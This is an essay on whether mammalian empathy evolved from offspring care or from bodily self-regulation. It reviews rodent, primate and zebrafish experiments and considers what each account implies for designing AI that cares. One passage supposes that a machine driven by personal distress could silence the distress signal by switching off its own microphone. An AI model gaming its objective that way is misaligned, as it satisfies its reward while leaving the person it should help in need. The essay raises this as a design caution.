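# Where mammalian empathy comes from, and what its origins suggest for designing AI that cares

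## Why would the origin of empathy matter to someone designing an AI?

Empathy is a broad term for sharing, understanding or being moved by another individual's state. Humans have it, and other mammals show at least some of its components. Researchers have two accounts of where it came from. The first is that the brain systems that make mammals look after helpless young later came to respond to other individuals as well. The second is that an animal's feelings for others grow out of how it senses, predicts and regulates its own internal condition. The two accounts can overlap, since a parent also has a body to regulate. They matter for AI because some researchers hope to build machines that care about people, and animals, including humans, are the only working examples of caring available to study.

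One way to build such a machine is to copy the relevant brain circuits. Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things, a formula written by its programmers scores the results, and the system learns to do whatever scores well. Innate drives play a similar role in brains. They make pain feel bad, and they make food feel good when an animal is hungry. Presumably some of them also make another person's suffering feel bad. A designer taking this approach would work out how those drives operate in the brain and write an equivalent into the machine's scoring formula. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes pursues a detailed version in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton appealed to the same idea more loosely when he called for AI with "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says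 tech companies should imbue AI models*).

The alternative is to cultivate vulnerability. The designer gives the machine a condition of its own, such as a store of energy, that it must keep within bounds to go on working, and expects care for others to develop from this need to look after itself. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) builds on earlier proposals by Man, Leonardo Christov-Moore and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. It defines vulnerability as a loop in which the worse the agent's condition gets, the harder it is for the agent to repair. A robot whose motors weaken as its battery drains would be vulnerable in this sense, because the longer it waits to recharge, the harder it is to reach the charger.

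Both proposals rely on a biological claim about how empathy arose. Concluding that an AI should be built the same way takes several more steps, and the word "empathy" complicates the first.

### What a crying child sets off

Suppose a man on a park bench hears a child crying behind him. He might have several different reactions, and researchers have called nearly all of them "empathy."

His heart may speed up and his mood sink before he has turned round. This is state matching, in which an observer's bodily or emotional state comes to resemble another's. Older papers call it emotional contagion. It takes very little understanding. When one newborn in a room starts crying, the rest may join in, and the primatologist Frans de Waal (2008), in *Putting the Altruism Back into Altruism*, compares this to a flock of birds taking off because one of them took fright. Infants in experiments can distinguish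 a recording of their own cry from another infant's, according to *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, so psychoanalysts were too simple in their earlier view that such babies could not tell their own distress from anyone else's. Still, a baby in a pram next to the bench could howl along with the child without knowing what was wrong or wanting to do anything about it.

Affective empathy is a wider notion that covers any change in the observer's state caused by the other's, whether or not the two end up alike. If the child is shrieking with rage and the man feels sad in response, that is affective empathy even though their feelings differ. If the child then starts to laugh and the man's mood lifts, that counts too, so affective empathy need not involve distress. Some researchers define empathy more strictly. The neuroscientist Tania Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity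 of the social and relational*, requires that the observer have a feeling like the other person's, that the other person's feeling set it off, and that the observer know this. By her standard, the baby in the pram has caught a feeling but has not empathised.

Cognitive empathy is knowing what state another is in, and it can come without any concern for them. A nursery worker on her lunch break may recognise that a child's cry is tired rather than hurt and go on eating. Someone who enjoys making children cry may recognise it too. There is fairly good evidence that this ability is separate from sharing feelings. Singer reports no significant correlation between the two across individuals, so people who empathise strongly are not especially good at working out what others think, or the reverse. In psychopathy, the ability to work out others' states is intact and the sharing of feelings is reduced.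 Autistic people tend to have difficulty working out others' states, but researchers find no deficit in sharing feelings once they allow for alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions that can accompany autism. De Waal uses "cognitive empathy" to mean a shared feeling together with a grasp of what caused it, so animals must do more to meet his definition. Cognitive empathy in the first sense is easy to isolate in software. One of Yoshida and Man's agents has it if it receives its partner's energy level as an additional input, even though none of its goals depend on that number.

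The crying may also just irritate the man. Personal distress is an observer's own discomfort at another's suffering, and the man can relieve his by soothing the child or by moving to a bench out of earshot. Personal distress is a form of affective empathy in the broad sense, but *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations* defines it as a feeling that need not resemble the other person's. Acting on it can look a lot like kindness. When an infant rhesus monkey screams after a punishment, other infants embrace it, mount it or pile on top of it, and de Waal thinks they do so to calm their own arousal.

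Empathic concern is the motivation to improve another's condition, whether or not the observer shares the feeling. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), the psychologist Dan Batson describes it as an emotion directed at someone in need, such as sympathy, compassion or tenderness, and argues that it makes people want the other's welfare as an end in itself. A person who feels this concern may be calm while helping, and may not need to hear the other's distress. A father who learns by text message that his daughter is crying at school can feel concern just from thinking about her situation.

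So we can't tell which of these moved the man just by seeing him pick up the child. The difference matters a lot to a designer, because a machine with an equivalent of personal distress needs only for the signal to stop, and it could stop the signal by switching off its own microphone. People who want an AI that cares usually mean something closer to empathic concern. The neuroscientist Jean Decety, who studies helping in rats, also said in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *The Bonds of Empathy* (2012) that empathy does not automatically lead to altruism, even in humans.

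### Keeping a body within bounds

The vulnerability route borrows three ideas from physiology, and a drink of water illustrates all of them.

The concentration of salts and other dissolved substances in an animal's blood has to stay roughly constant. It rises when the animal loses water, and specialised brain regions detect the rise. This is an example of interoception, the sensing of the body's internal condition, which also covers heartbeat, temperature, hunger and pain. The animal becomes thirsty, and its brain releases vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. The concentration then falls. Keeping an internal variable within livable bounds is called homeostasis. As described so far, it works much like a thermostat, correcting an error that has already appeared.

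Correction alone would be too slow. Water takes a while to get from the gut into the blood, so an animal that drank until its blood had recovered would drink far too much. *Neurochemical Aspects of the Role of Thirst in Body Fluid Homeostasis* describes how thirst instead fades within a few minutes, before the gut has absorbed the water. In *Neural basis for regulation of vasopressin secretion by anticipated disturbances in osmolality*, Kim, Madara and colleagues (2021) recorded the same kind of anticipation in the mouse neurons that release vasopressin. They kept mice short of water and then put a bowl in the cage. The neurons went quiet when the bowl arrived, before the mice had drunk anything, whereas the concentration of the blood starts to drop only 10 to 15 minutes after drinking begins. The response to the bowl built up during training, so the mice had to learn it. Food has the opposite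 effect, and Yang, Wang and Oka (2021) note in *Predicting changes in osmolality* that a few bites are enough to bring on thirst.

Allostasis is the regulation of the body in advance, by predicting what it will need. *An interoceptive model of energy allostasis linking metabolic and mental health* sets out the general theory, in which the brain maintains a model of the body, uses it to predict the signals the body will send, and revises the model when the signals turn out differently. As described here, the theory involves only a brain and its own body, so the claim that predicting one's own thirst is related to caring about a stranger's child needs separate evidence.

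### Why it evolved and how it works

Biologists can explain why the man on the bench gets up in two ways. A proximate explanation describes how the response works in a living animal: the sound reaches his ears, certain cells fire, and his muscles tense, all in ways shaped by his upbringing. An ultimate, or evolutionary, explanation describes why natural selection favoured animals that respond this way. Perhaps adults who reacted to the cries of their young raised more of them. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen’s four questions*, uses fever to show the difference. The proximate explanation covers the mechanisms that detect cues and raise body temperature, and how they develop in the individual. The evolutionary explanation covers the advantage that fever gives and the history of the trait.

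The word "ultimate" is confusing. Ernst Mayr, the biologist who introduced the terms "proximate" and "ultimate", later recommended "evolutionary" instead of "ultimate". *More on how and why*, a 2013 reply by critics of his scheme, lists defenders who disagree about whether "ultimate" refers to a trait's function or its history. Batson uses "ultimate goal" to mean something a person wants for its own sake, which belongs to the proximate side. The distinction has held up better than the vocabulary. According to *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, the main camps in the dispute still agree that nobody should mix up the two kinds of explanation.

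People who confuse why a behavior evolved with what motivates it often assume that because helping evolved by benefiting the helper's genes, helpers must secretly be after that benefit. De Waal counters with the example of sex, which evolved because it produces offspring. As far as anyone knows, animals are unaware of the connection, and humans usually have sex for other reasons. He calls this separation of motive from evolutionary function motivational autonomy. In a shorter essay, *With a Little Help from a Friend* (2007), he suggests that natural selection may have favored helping over many generations because its benefits outweighed its drawbacks, leaving animals with a spontaneous impulse to help.

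An engineer can try to copy the machinery behind that impulse, but not the selection that produced it, because selection is a fact about which ancestors left more descendants, and a machine has no ancestors. A laboratory could breed simulated agents under similar pressures, but that would start a new history, which might not produce the same machinery.

Empathy's evolutionary history may still be a clue to which of its parts belong together. Vickers, Seidler and colleagues (2023), in *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes*, start from the idea that human helping is an extension of rescuing helpless offspring. If that is right, sensitivity to distress should come with a readiness to move. They cite an experiment in which people hit harder in a whack-a-mole game after hearing infant cries than after hearing adult cries or birdsong. In their own study, participants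 gave the most money to charities that offered babies and young children immediate, nurturing help, and this pattern of giving was associated with more activity in brain regions that prepare movement. Only 29 people contributed usable scans, and a correlation cannot show that the readiness to move caused the giving. Still, designers could check whether a machine that has the feeling but not the readiness to act is missing part of the mechanism. If care grew out of bodily regulation instead, a designer would be most likely to leave out the observer's own body by accident.

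The origin of empathy gives only a hint about how to design an AI. CARTA's *Empathy*, an encyclopedia entry from a research centre on human origins, acknowledges that nobody can test the parental origin of empathy directly. Parts that evolved together may also work perfectly well separately.

### Three tests

Experiments have to do the rest, and there are three things to ask of them.

To test whether a part is necessary for care, researchers can silence a group of cells or block a hormone and see whether the animal still looks after others. If it stops, the part looks necessary, but such results need careful reading. When Kim and colleagues silenced one small region of the forebrain in the mice with the water bowl, the vasopressin neurons no longer went quiet when the bowl arrived. The mice still drank, though they took longer to start, so the region was necessary for the anticipation but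 not for drinking. Results can also mislead in other ways, some of which *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* discusses. Damage in one place can upset distant circuits, so that a behaviour disappears even though the circuitry for it has survived. Or the surviving circuits can adapt and the behaviour returns, which makes an important part look dispensable. Most of this evidence comes from animals, because the operations would be unethical in people.

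Testing whether care appears when the part is added is closer to a designer's problem. In one test of this kind, reported in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, mice licked for water about 508 times while researchers used light to switch on their thirst neurons, and control mice licked about 3 times. A part that passes this test may still fail the removal test, because, as *Advancements in the Quest to Map, Monitor, and Manipulate Neural Circuitry* points out, brains often have more than one circuit for the same job. That should matter much less to an engineer, who needs only one arrangement that works, than to a neuroscientist trying to locate care in the brain.

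Neurons that drive a behaviour in an animal may not produce it without the rest of that animal. The mouse that made those 508 licks had a tongue, a gut and a lifetime's practice at drinking, all of which the same neurons in a dish would lack. Even in an intact animal, *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits* warns, the whole brain readjusts to any interference, so a change in behaviour may not come from the manipulated cells alone. Byrnes has a similar worry about his own programme. Human social drives have always operated in someone with a human body, growing up in a human culture at human speed, and he does not assume that the same drives would produce the same behaviour in an AI.

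Simulated agents come closest to a direct test, since their builders can list every part they have. But they are so simple that their success is weak evidence about anything as complicated as a person responding to a crying child. They can still help designers compare giving a machine a social reward with making it vulnerable. If a social reward produces lasting care in a machine that has no needs of its own, the case for making machines vulnerable gets weaker. If the reward works only when the machine also has an internal state to maintain, then copying the circuit would mean copying some of the body too.

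## Did empathy evolve from care for offspring?

Every mammal begins life unable to feed itself. According to the parental-care hypothesis, empathy began as a response to this helplessness. Parents who noticed when their young were in trouble, and were upset enough to help, raised more offspring than indifferent parents did.

The neuroscientist Paul MacLean made an early version of the argument in 1985. He suggested that the separation call, the cry of a young mammal that has lost contact with its mother, may be the oldest mammalian vocalisation. The call helps the young animal only if somebody answers it. De Waal, in *Empathy in Primates and Other Mammals*, cites MacLean for the idea that the cry also agitates the parent, which gives the parent its own reason to make the crying stop. Birds seem to have something similar. Decety, Norman and colleagues (2012), in *A neurobehavioral evolutionary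 perspective on the mechanisms underlying empathy*, describe hens that became more alert, preened less and showed changes in eye temperature when they watched their chicks undergo something mildly unpleasant. Researchers could distinguish this reaction from the one hens have when the same thing happens to them.

So far this explains only why parents respond to their own young. Their care can extend to other individuals because a brain cannot inspect genes. It reacts to cues, such as a small animal's distressed cry, and those cues may come from another parent's offspring. Kuroda, Fukumitsu and colleagues, in *Parental Brain Through Time*, note that misplaced parental care is common for this reason, even between species. In a 1969 experiment by the psychologist William Wilsoncroft, mother rats could press a bar to make a pup slide down a chute into the cage. One of them kept pressing the bar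 and carrying pups to her nest for three hours and hundreds of deliveries, evidently regardless of whose they were.

This sloppiness need not be a problem for the theory. In kin selection, genes spread because they lead animals to help relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. Decety and colleagues point out that kin selection does not require animals to recognise their relatives. If most of the distressed infants an animal hears are its own, helping any distressed infant will work nearly as well as helping only its own.

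The evidence that care for infants extended to adults is thinner. De Waal observes that mammals still make distress calls as adults, which they presumably would not do if the calls never brought help. Primates lick and clean one another's wounds, and researchers have seen injured male macaques return temporarily to their native group, where they were more likely to get this treatment. Decety and colleagues propose that evolution reused the motivation to care for young, along with parts of the brain's reward and pain systems, to support relationships between unrelated group members. That would explain why caring for a friend can feel good and losing one can hurt. But this account is a reconstruction, and the evidence would look much the same if friendship had evolved its own mechanisms.

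An animal that ran to everybody in distress would also waste a lot of effort. De Waal answers that animals catch emotions more readily from those they are close to, so even a crude rule of approaching whoever upsets them would mostly lead them to offspring and companions. He calls this blind attraction "preconcern", and he thinks it explains why infant rhesus monkeys pile onto a screaming peer. If they only wanted to calm themselves, they could run to their mothers. Instead they go to the peer, without any sign of knowing what is wrong. On this view, the tendency to approach evolved first, and an understanding of the other's situation evolved later, in some species.

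### Preston's comparison with pup retrieval

The psychologist Stephanie Preston, who developed the perception-action model of empathy with de Waal, gives the most detailed version of the hypothesis in *The Origins of Altruism in Offspring Care* (2013). She limits it to what she calls altruistic responding, in which someone perceives another's distress or need and helps at a cost to themselves. This excludes, for example, sharing food with a neighbour who will return the favour. Her model for altruistic responding is pup retrieval, in which a rat carries stray pups back to the nest. Preston proposes that human rescue and pup retrieval are homologous, meaning they are similar because they descend from the same ancestral behaviour.

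She supports this with ten parallels. Four are physiological, including roles for oxytocin and the brain's reward system. The other six are behavioural and are more useful for predicting when people will help.

Caring for offspring and helping a victim are similar in that neither is limited to mothers, and both depend on whether the urge to approach outweighs the urge to avoid. Female rats that have never given birth usually avoid pups at first, and start looking after them only after several days in their company. Preston thinks a human bystander is in a similar position, drawn to the victim but also wanting to avoid the danger, and acts on whichever urge is stronger. The urge to approach is stronger when the victim is vulnerable and obviously distressed, when close contact is rewarding, and when the bystander knows what to do. Rats are equipped to retrieve pups, and Preston argues that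 people, too, feel the strongest urge to help when they can do what the situation requires.

Suppose a toddler falls into a pond. The child is helpless, visibly distressed and in immediate need, and an adult who can swim knows what to do. Preston's account implies that this adult may jump in before thinking, even if he isn't unusually selfless. An adult who can't swim may care just as much and still freeze. Now suppose a colleague is slowly going bankrupt. He may need help more than many people who get it, but he hides his distress, the harm will arrive over months, and it's unclear what anyone should do. He is also an adult who could be expected to look after himself. The urge to help him should be weak, and if people do help, it will probably be for other reasons, such as friendship or principle.

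Several predictions about human rescue follow. Training should make people more willing to intervene as well as better at it. People should help strangers too, because the situation triggers the response rather than the relationship. Men should rescue as readily as women when the response needs strength or physical risk-taking, since the underlying system was never exclusive to mothers. A group of bystanders who do nothing may be unsure what to do rather than callous.

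The findings of Vickers and colleagues fit this, since their participants gave most to charities offering immediate care to the very young. But most of these predictions also follow from a theory in which people roughly weigh how much good they can do, because help does the most good when the victim is helpless and the helper is competent. To separate the theories, researchers would have to vary something that would affect a parental instinct without changing how much good the help does. For example, they could give two victims the same need but make one look more like a baby. People's readiness to move after hearing an infant's cry is better evidence for Preston's theory, because hitting a toy mole harder doesn't help an infant.

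### From guarding eggs to sharing childcare

If empathy came from parenting, the next question is where parenting came from. Most animals give their young no care. Kuroda and colleagues estimate that about 30% of bony fish species, 25% of amphibians, 10% of reptiles and 97% of birds give at least some. In mammals, all mothers provide care and fewer than 10% of fathers do, so one might therefore look for the origin of mammalian parenting in a trait specific to females.

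Kuroda and colleagues propose that the parenting circuit of mammals derives from neurons that controlled older reproductive behaviours in the medial preoptic area (MPOA), a part of the hypothalamus that mammals need for parental behaviour. In living fish, the father provides care more often than the mother, and care typically consists of guarding eggs, which they interpret as an extension of guarding a territory. In mammals, the part of the MPOA most important for looking after pups overlaps with a region that controls male sexual behaviour in every vertebrate tested so far. Male mating also activates this part, and damaging it stops mice of both sexes from retrieving pups but leaves female mating intact. They therefore think the circuit probably did not begin as part of female reproduction.

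In Kuroda and colleagues' reconstruction, mothers took over most of the care of offspring when vertebrates moved onto land. The ancestors of mammals were already keeping their eggs or young moist in the Carboniferous, roughly 360 to 300 million years ago. Much later, in the Jurassic, small nocturnal ancestors became warm-blooded, and their young needed heat and milk from the mother for longer. Producing milk uses the mother's own energy and nutrients, and the researchers suggest that the brain circuit for parental care may at this point have acquired a control linked to nutrition, to balance the needs of the young against hers. If so, the parental account of empathy's origins and the account based on bodily regulation both involve the same few cubic millimetres of brain.

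They then take up the older idea that adult social life was built on this circuit. Group living, shared infant care, empathy and altruism may have emerged mainly because they supported growing offspring for longer. They call this a working hypothesis, and it is more speculative than their anatomy. The preoptic area is involved in parental care in doves, turkeys, poison frogs and fish as well as in mammals, although care appears to have evolved many times independently. Evolution seems able to recruit the same region repeatedly, so even if parenting and comforting both depend on the MPOA, that would not by itself show that one descended from the other. Evidence that the same individual cells drive both would be more convincing, and researchers tested this possibility in mice in 2026.

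In *Mothers and Others* (2009), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argues that later, in the human line, fathers, grandmothers, older siblings and others regularly helped mothers raise children, a system called cooperative breeding. Human children take so long to become self-sufficient that a mother could hardly have managed alone. A young chimpanzee has its mother more or less to itself, but a human infant had to win over several possible carers and work out which of them was well disposed. Infants who were good at reading and engaging other people would have received more care. Hrdy's account therefore adds selection on infants to selection on carers, and it explains cognitive empathy better than the basic parental hypothesis does.

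Judith Burkart and colleagues (2014) tested part of this idea in *The Evolutionary Origin of Human Hyper-Cooperation*. They gave 24 groups from 15 primate species, including humans, the same kind of apparatus, which let an individual deliver food to the rest of the group but get none for itself. The best predictor of how much a species gave was how much of its infant care came from individuals other than the mother. However, 15 species is a small sample, and giving food to groupmates who may be content is different from responding to distress.

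Chimpanzees console one another even though they share little infant care, which makes it hard to argue that concern originated in cooperative breeding. De Waal retells the case of Yoni, a young chimpanzee raised at home by the psychologist Nadia Ladygina-Kohts. Yoni would refuse to come down from the roof for food, but he came at once when she pretended to cry. He ran around her as if looking for whoever had hurt her, and tried to pull her hands away from her eyes. If her crying had merely been unpleasant to him, he could have stayed on the roof. This is an anecdote about one unusual ape, but de Waal considers the reaction typical of the species. It's more plausible that shared childcare strengthened a capacity our ancestors already had.

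### A selfish reason to catch fear

An animal may benefit from sharing another's distress even if it never helps anyone. A rat that freezes when its neighbour does might survive a cat it hasn't noticed, whether or not it cares about the neighbour. The neuroscientists Christian Keysers and Valeria Gazzola, with various colleagues, have argued that state matching persisted in evolution because it lets animals use their neighbours as sentinels and prepare for a threat before meeting it themselves.

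It is hard to tell whether an animal that reacts to another's distress is being kind. In 1959 the psychologist Russell Church trained rats to press a lever for food and found that they stopped when a rat in the next cage received electric shocks. They may have felt for their neighbour, but De Waal, who is usually willing to credit animals with empathy, concedes that they may just have been afraid that something bad was about to happen to them. The review *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* attributes emotional contagion to rodents but treats empathy as an open question, because nobody knows whether the witness is aware that the distress belongs to the other animal.

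If state matching grew out of care, it should be strongest between animals with a bond, whereas if it serves to detect danger, a stranger's fear should be nearly as informative as a friend's. In an experiment that both de Waal and Decety and colleagues discuss, researchers injected pairs of mice with a dilute acid that causes a mild stomach ache. A mouse writhed more if its partner was writhing too, but only if the two were cage mates, which seems to support an origin in care. In *Bidirectional cingulate-dependent danger information transfer across rats* (2019), however, Yingying Han, Keysers, Gazzola and colleagues report that rats watching another rat receive shocks froze to a similar extent whether the other was familiar or a stranger. Rats that had experienced shocks themselves responded more strongly. The watcher's reaction also affected how much the shocked rat froze, and simulations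 suggested that this mutual influence would help a group detect danger.

The evidence from each species therefore roughly supports a different theory. The difference may lie in the emotion rather than the species, because a neighbour's stomach pain is a poor sign that a predator is near. Familiarity is also an imperfect test, because an animal may get more reliable warnings from a companion whose habits it knows than from a stranger.

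A related proposal is that empathy evolved to make group living possible. Animals in a group have to move together, respond to threats together and find food and water, and de Waal himself thinks that matching one another's states helps with all of this. It may also strengthen bonds. This is quite a persuasive explanation of contagion, and it fits animals such as shoaling fish that live together without raising their young together. It does less to explain why helplessness in particular attracts care, which the parental hypothesis was meant to explain, because the weakest member of a herd that only needed coordination would be the least useful one to stay close to.

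### Fish that catch fear but raise no young

Zebrafish live in shoals but don't care for their offspring. They scatter their eggs, leave them, and will eat them if given the chance. If zebrafish share one another's fear, parental care is very unlikely to be the reason.

Injured zebrafish release an alarm substance from their skin, and fish that smell it dart about erratically and then freeze. Akinrinade, Kareklas and colleagues (2023) used this reaction in *Evolutionarily conserved role of oxytocin in social fear contagion in zebrafish*. They put a single observer fish in a tank next to an unfamiliar shoal of two males and two females. The observer could see the shoal but not smell its water. After five minutes, the researchers added either alarm substance or plain water to the shoal's tank and filmed the observer for another ten minutes.

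Normal observers froze more when the shoal was alarmed. The team then tested three lines of mutants. One could not make the fish version of oxytocin, a signalling molecule involved in birth, bonding and parenting in mammals, and the other two each lacked one of its receptors. None of the three lines froze significantly more when the shoal was alarmed. With 12 to 20 fish in each group, the test could have missed a small increase, but this worry is less serious because the fish that could not make oxytocin began to catch fear from the shoal when Akinrinade and colleagues injected them with it. The team describes oxytocin as both necessary and sufficient for the contagion, where "sufficient" means that replacing it was enough to restore the response in an otherwise intact fish.

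A fish can copy its neighbours' movements without sharing their fear, so the team ran another test with video. An observer sat between two screens for five minutes. One showed a fish swimming normally, and the other showed the same fish with three 40-second bouts of darting and freezing. Then both screens switched to normal swimming, and the observer could go where it liked. Normal observers preferred the side where they had seen distress, while the mutants preferred the side where the fish had stayed calm, even though they had paid just as much attention to the distressed fish. Most of these groups had 25 or 26 fish. Because both screens now showed identical behaviour, the observers must have remembered something about what they had seen earlier, and simple imitation would not explain their preferences.

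*Oxytocin enhances observational fear in mice* reports a matching result in mammals. Oxytocin strengthened the fear that mice learned from watching others, and blocking its receptor prevented it, but neither treatment changed ordinary fear conditioning. The brain regions involved in the fish also appear to correspond to those involved in the same process in rodents. If fish and mammals inherited this mechanism from a common ancestor, that ancestor lived more than 400 million years ago, well before anything resembling mammalian motherhood.

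One objection to this conclusion is that the ancestors of zebrafish might have cared for their young and later lost the habit. But care in fish mostly means guarding eggs, which don't make distress calls, so those ancestors would still have had little use for sensitivity to distress. A better objection is that fish and mammals may have evolved the same use of oxytocin independently, much as different animals recruited the preoptic area for parenting. Oxytocin has many functions. The neuroscientist Hans Hofmann told the Associated Press (2023) that it works more like a thermostat for what is socially important at the moment, and so may prompt an animal to flee as well as to court. In zebrafish, it doesn't even reliably promote social behavior. *Social isolation modulates appetite and avoidance behavior via a common oxytocinergic circuit* cites work in which fish without a working oxytocin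 receptor showed enhanced social development.

Even if the mechanisms evolved separately, the fish show that an animal can have state matching without parental care. In the same Associated Press report, the ecologist Carl Safina called contagious fear the most basic form of empathy and said it is valuable when any member of a group may be the first to spot a predator. Calm also seems to spread among zebrafish. According to *Emotions spread like contagious diseases*, fish given the anti-anxiety drug citalopram spent less time near the bottom of the tank, and untreated fish in the same tank became less anxious too. That makes sense if fish rely on each other for information about safety.

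### Could concern still have come from parenting?

The hypothesis is stronger if it covers only empathic concern and not state matching, in which an observer catches another's feeling. An animal that catches fear can flee, freeze or approach, and in rodents the response seems to depend on which feeling is caught. *Social contagion of pain and fear results in opposite social behaviors*, a meta-analysis of rodent experiments, reports that catching pain and catching fear have opposite effects on social behaviour. Something besides state matching must therefore determine whether the animal approaches the sufferer. Parental care is a good candidate, because a parent that left when its infant was distressed would probably lose it. Selection would have favoured parents who approached and kept responding until the distress ended.

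On this version, concern is a newer motivation that mammals added to a much older sensitivity. De Waal's preconcern would be an early form of that concern. Preston's account of rescue would need little change, since she was mainly explaining why people rush to help.

Normal zebrafish went towards the fish that had been distressed, even though distress in zebrafish signals local danger and a calm companion was available on the other screen. Akinrinade and colleagues suggest that this could be prosocial, because company reduces fear in zebrafish, but they say further evidence is needed. If the observers were trying to help, concern does not need a history of parental care either. But they may have been trying to find out what had frightened the other fish, which would be useful to them whatever happened to it. The experiment could not show whether approaching helped the other fish, which was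 a recording.

Studying mammals alone cannot settle the question, because every mammal species has maternal care and so none can serve as a comparison. Fish are more promising, since some species care for their young and others do not. Researchers could take related species from each group, put a live, distressed fish within reach of an observer fish, and see whether the observer's arrival calms it and whether the observer stays until it is calm. If only the species that care for their young behave this way, the narrower hypothesis gains considerable support. If the species that don't provide care do it just as often, the hypothesis is probably wrong.

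## Do parenting and comforting use the same brain cells?

Mice allow a more direct test than fish, though of a narrower claim. Researchers can find the neurons that make a mouse look after pups, switch them off, and see whether the mouse also becomes worse at comforting distressed adults. If it does, the two behaviours rely on some of the same neurons. The obvious place to start is the medial preoptic area (MPOA), because neuroscientists already understand fairly well what its cells do when a mouse meets a pup.

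### From a pup's call to a parent's grooming

A mouse pup that has rolled out of the nest calls at a pitch too high for humans to hear. Adults can also smell the pup and, when close enough, detect other chemical signals and feel its body. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) reviews how these cues reach the brain. The cues can partly stand in for one another. In a 1956 experiment, mother rats that had lost one sense responded to pups almost normally, but those that had lost two or more did much worse.

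Virgin female mice usually look after a strange pup or ignore it, while virgin males usually attack it. Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014), in *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, traced the attacks to the vomeronasal organ, a second organ of smell in the nose. Virgin males with a mutation that disables this organ attacked far less, and many of them carried the pups to a nest and groomed them. Normal males change in a similar way after mating, at about the time their own pups are due. The team, from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, concluded that a male's brain contains circuits for both attacking pups and caring for them.

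Wu and colleagues looked for the circuit for care by tracking c-fos, a gene that neurons switch on after a burst of activity. In mice that had just looked after pups, many of the active cells in the medial preoptic area (MPOA) also made galanin, a small signalling molecule. The researchers then used a virus to kill about 60% of the MPOA's galanin cells. Of 14 males that lost more than half of these cells, only 2 cared for pups three weeks after mating, compared with 9 of 12 littermates that kept theirs. Some virgin females that lost as many began attacking pups. Killing a similar share of another type of MPOA cell had no effect on males' parenting, so general damage to the area doesn't explain the result.

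The team also activated the galanin cells by giving them a light-sensitive protein and shining blue light into the MPOA whenever a virgin male touched a pup with his snout. Six males attacked in 18 of 19 trials without the light and in 2 of 18 trials with it. Under the light they also groomed the pups, often at length. The galanin cells therefore do well on two of the tests for a caring mechanism, because removing them impairs care and activating them produces some care in males that would otherwise usually attack.

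The galanin cells don't all do the same job, however. They send fibres to about 20 brain areas, with mostly different cells serving each one. In *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018) stimulated some of these branches separately. Stimulating the branch to the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that helps produce instinctive movements, made mice groom pups more and stopped virgin males from attacking them, but did not make the mice try harder to reach pups behind a barrier. Stimulating the branch to the ventral tegmental area (VTA), a midbrain region that contains dopamine neurons, made mice climb the barrier more often but didn't change how they treated the pups. Stimulating a branch to the medial amygdala, which processes social smells, made males fight each other less and made females less interested in an intruding male.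 Kohl and colleagues think this branch may keep other adults from competing with pups for a parent's attention.

Virgin males whose VTA branch was active climbed over to the pups and then attacked them. So the drive to reach a pup is separate from gentleness toward it, at least when researchers control the cells artificially. A designer who copied only the VTA branch might get a machine that sought people out but had no particular tendency to treat them well.

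The VTA's dopamine neurons project to the nucleus accumbens, where dopamine helps motivate animals to pursue things. Pups can be extremely rewarding. Jamieson and Kohl describe experiments in which female rats pressed a lever to obtain pups, sometimes more often than rats in the same set-up pressed it for cocaine. In virgin female mice learning to retrieve pups, the VTA's dopamine neurons were most active when the mouse touched a pup, and their activity declined as the mouse became more efficient. Briefly silencing these neurons during contact made the mouse worse at retrieving pups later. Dopamine therefore seems both to motivate mice to care for pups and to help them learn how.

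### How hormones and hunger change the response

Pregnancy prepares this circuit before the pups are born. Jamieson and Kohl report that the hormone oestradiol reduces the galanin cells' background firing but makes them easier to excite, while progesterone makes them grow new sites for incoming connections. Together, these changes make the cells respond more strongly and selectively to pups. Deleting the receptor for either hormone from the galanin cells prevents the usual increase in parental behaviour during pregnancy.

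Prolactin, the hormone best known for milk production, acts on the same area. Without prolactin receptors in the MPOA, mother mice still produce milk but don't look after their pups. In *A prolactin-receptive neural circuit drives maternal interactions with pups in mice*, Clarkson and colleagues (2026) linked this to the reward system by identifying prolactin-sensitive neurons that run from the MPOA to the VTA and become active when a mouse interacts with pups. Stimulating these neurons released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and made virgin females spend more time with pups. Inhibiting them blocked the dopamine release that pups normally cause, and removing prolactin's action on them prevented the usual increase in contact with pups after birth. A hormone can therefore make a mother more attentive by making her pups more rewarding.

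Prolactin also changes which other signals the brain can respond to. Logeman, Horvath and colleagues (2025), in *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting*, studied a group of neurons next to the MPOA that respond to pups in mothers but not in fathers or virgins. Their evidence suggests that prolactin leads these neurons to make receptors for oxytocin, which the same neurons in virgin females almost entirely lack. When the team activated the neurons in seven virgin females, the mice retrieved pups sooner and crouched over them for longer. Silencing them in seven mothers made no notable difference, probably because other mechanisms in mothers do the same job. Male hormones, by contrast, change a set of galanin cells in a way that promotes aggression towards pups.

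Hormones adjust parental behaviour, but they aren't always necessary for it. Jamieson and Kohl cite older experiments in which virgin female rodents came to accept pups, as in Preston's comparison, even after researchers removed their ovaries or pituitary glands. An adult that comforts a stressed companion is often neither pregnant nor nursing, so a circuit that served both parenting and comforting would have to work without the hormones of motherhood.

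Hunger can make virgin female mice attack pups within hours. In *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression*, Cao, Ammari and colleagues (2025) took food away from these mice, which normally ignore pups or look after them. About 60% then attacked pups, and giving the food back reduced the attacks. The hungry mice were no more likely than before to attack adult intruders. They also don't seem to have mistaken the pups for food, because the neurons that drive hunger usually become less active when a mouse detects food, but they became more active when the mouse investigated a pup.

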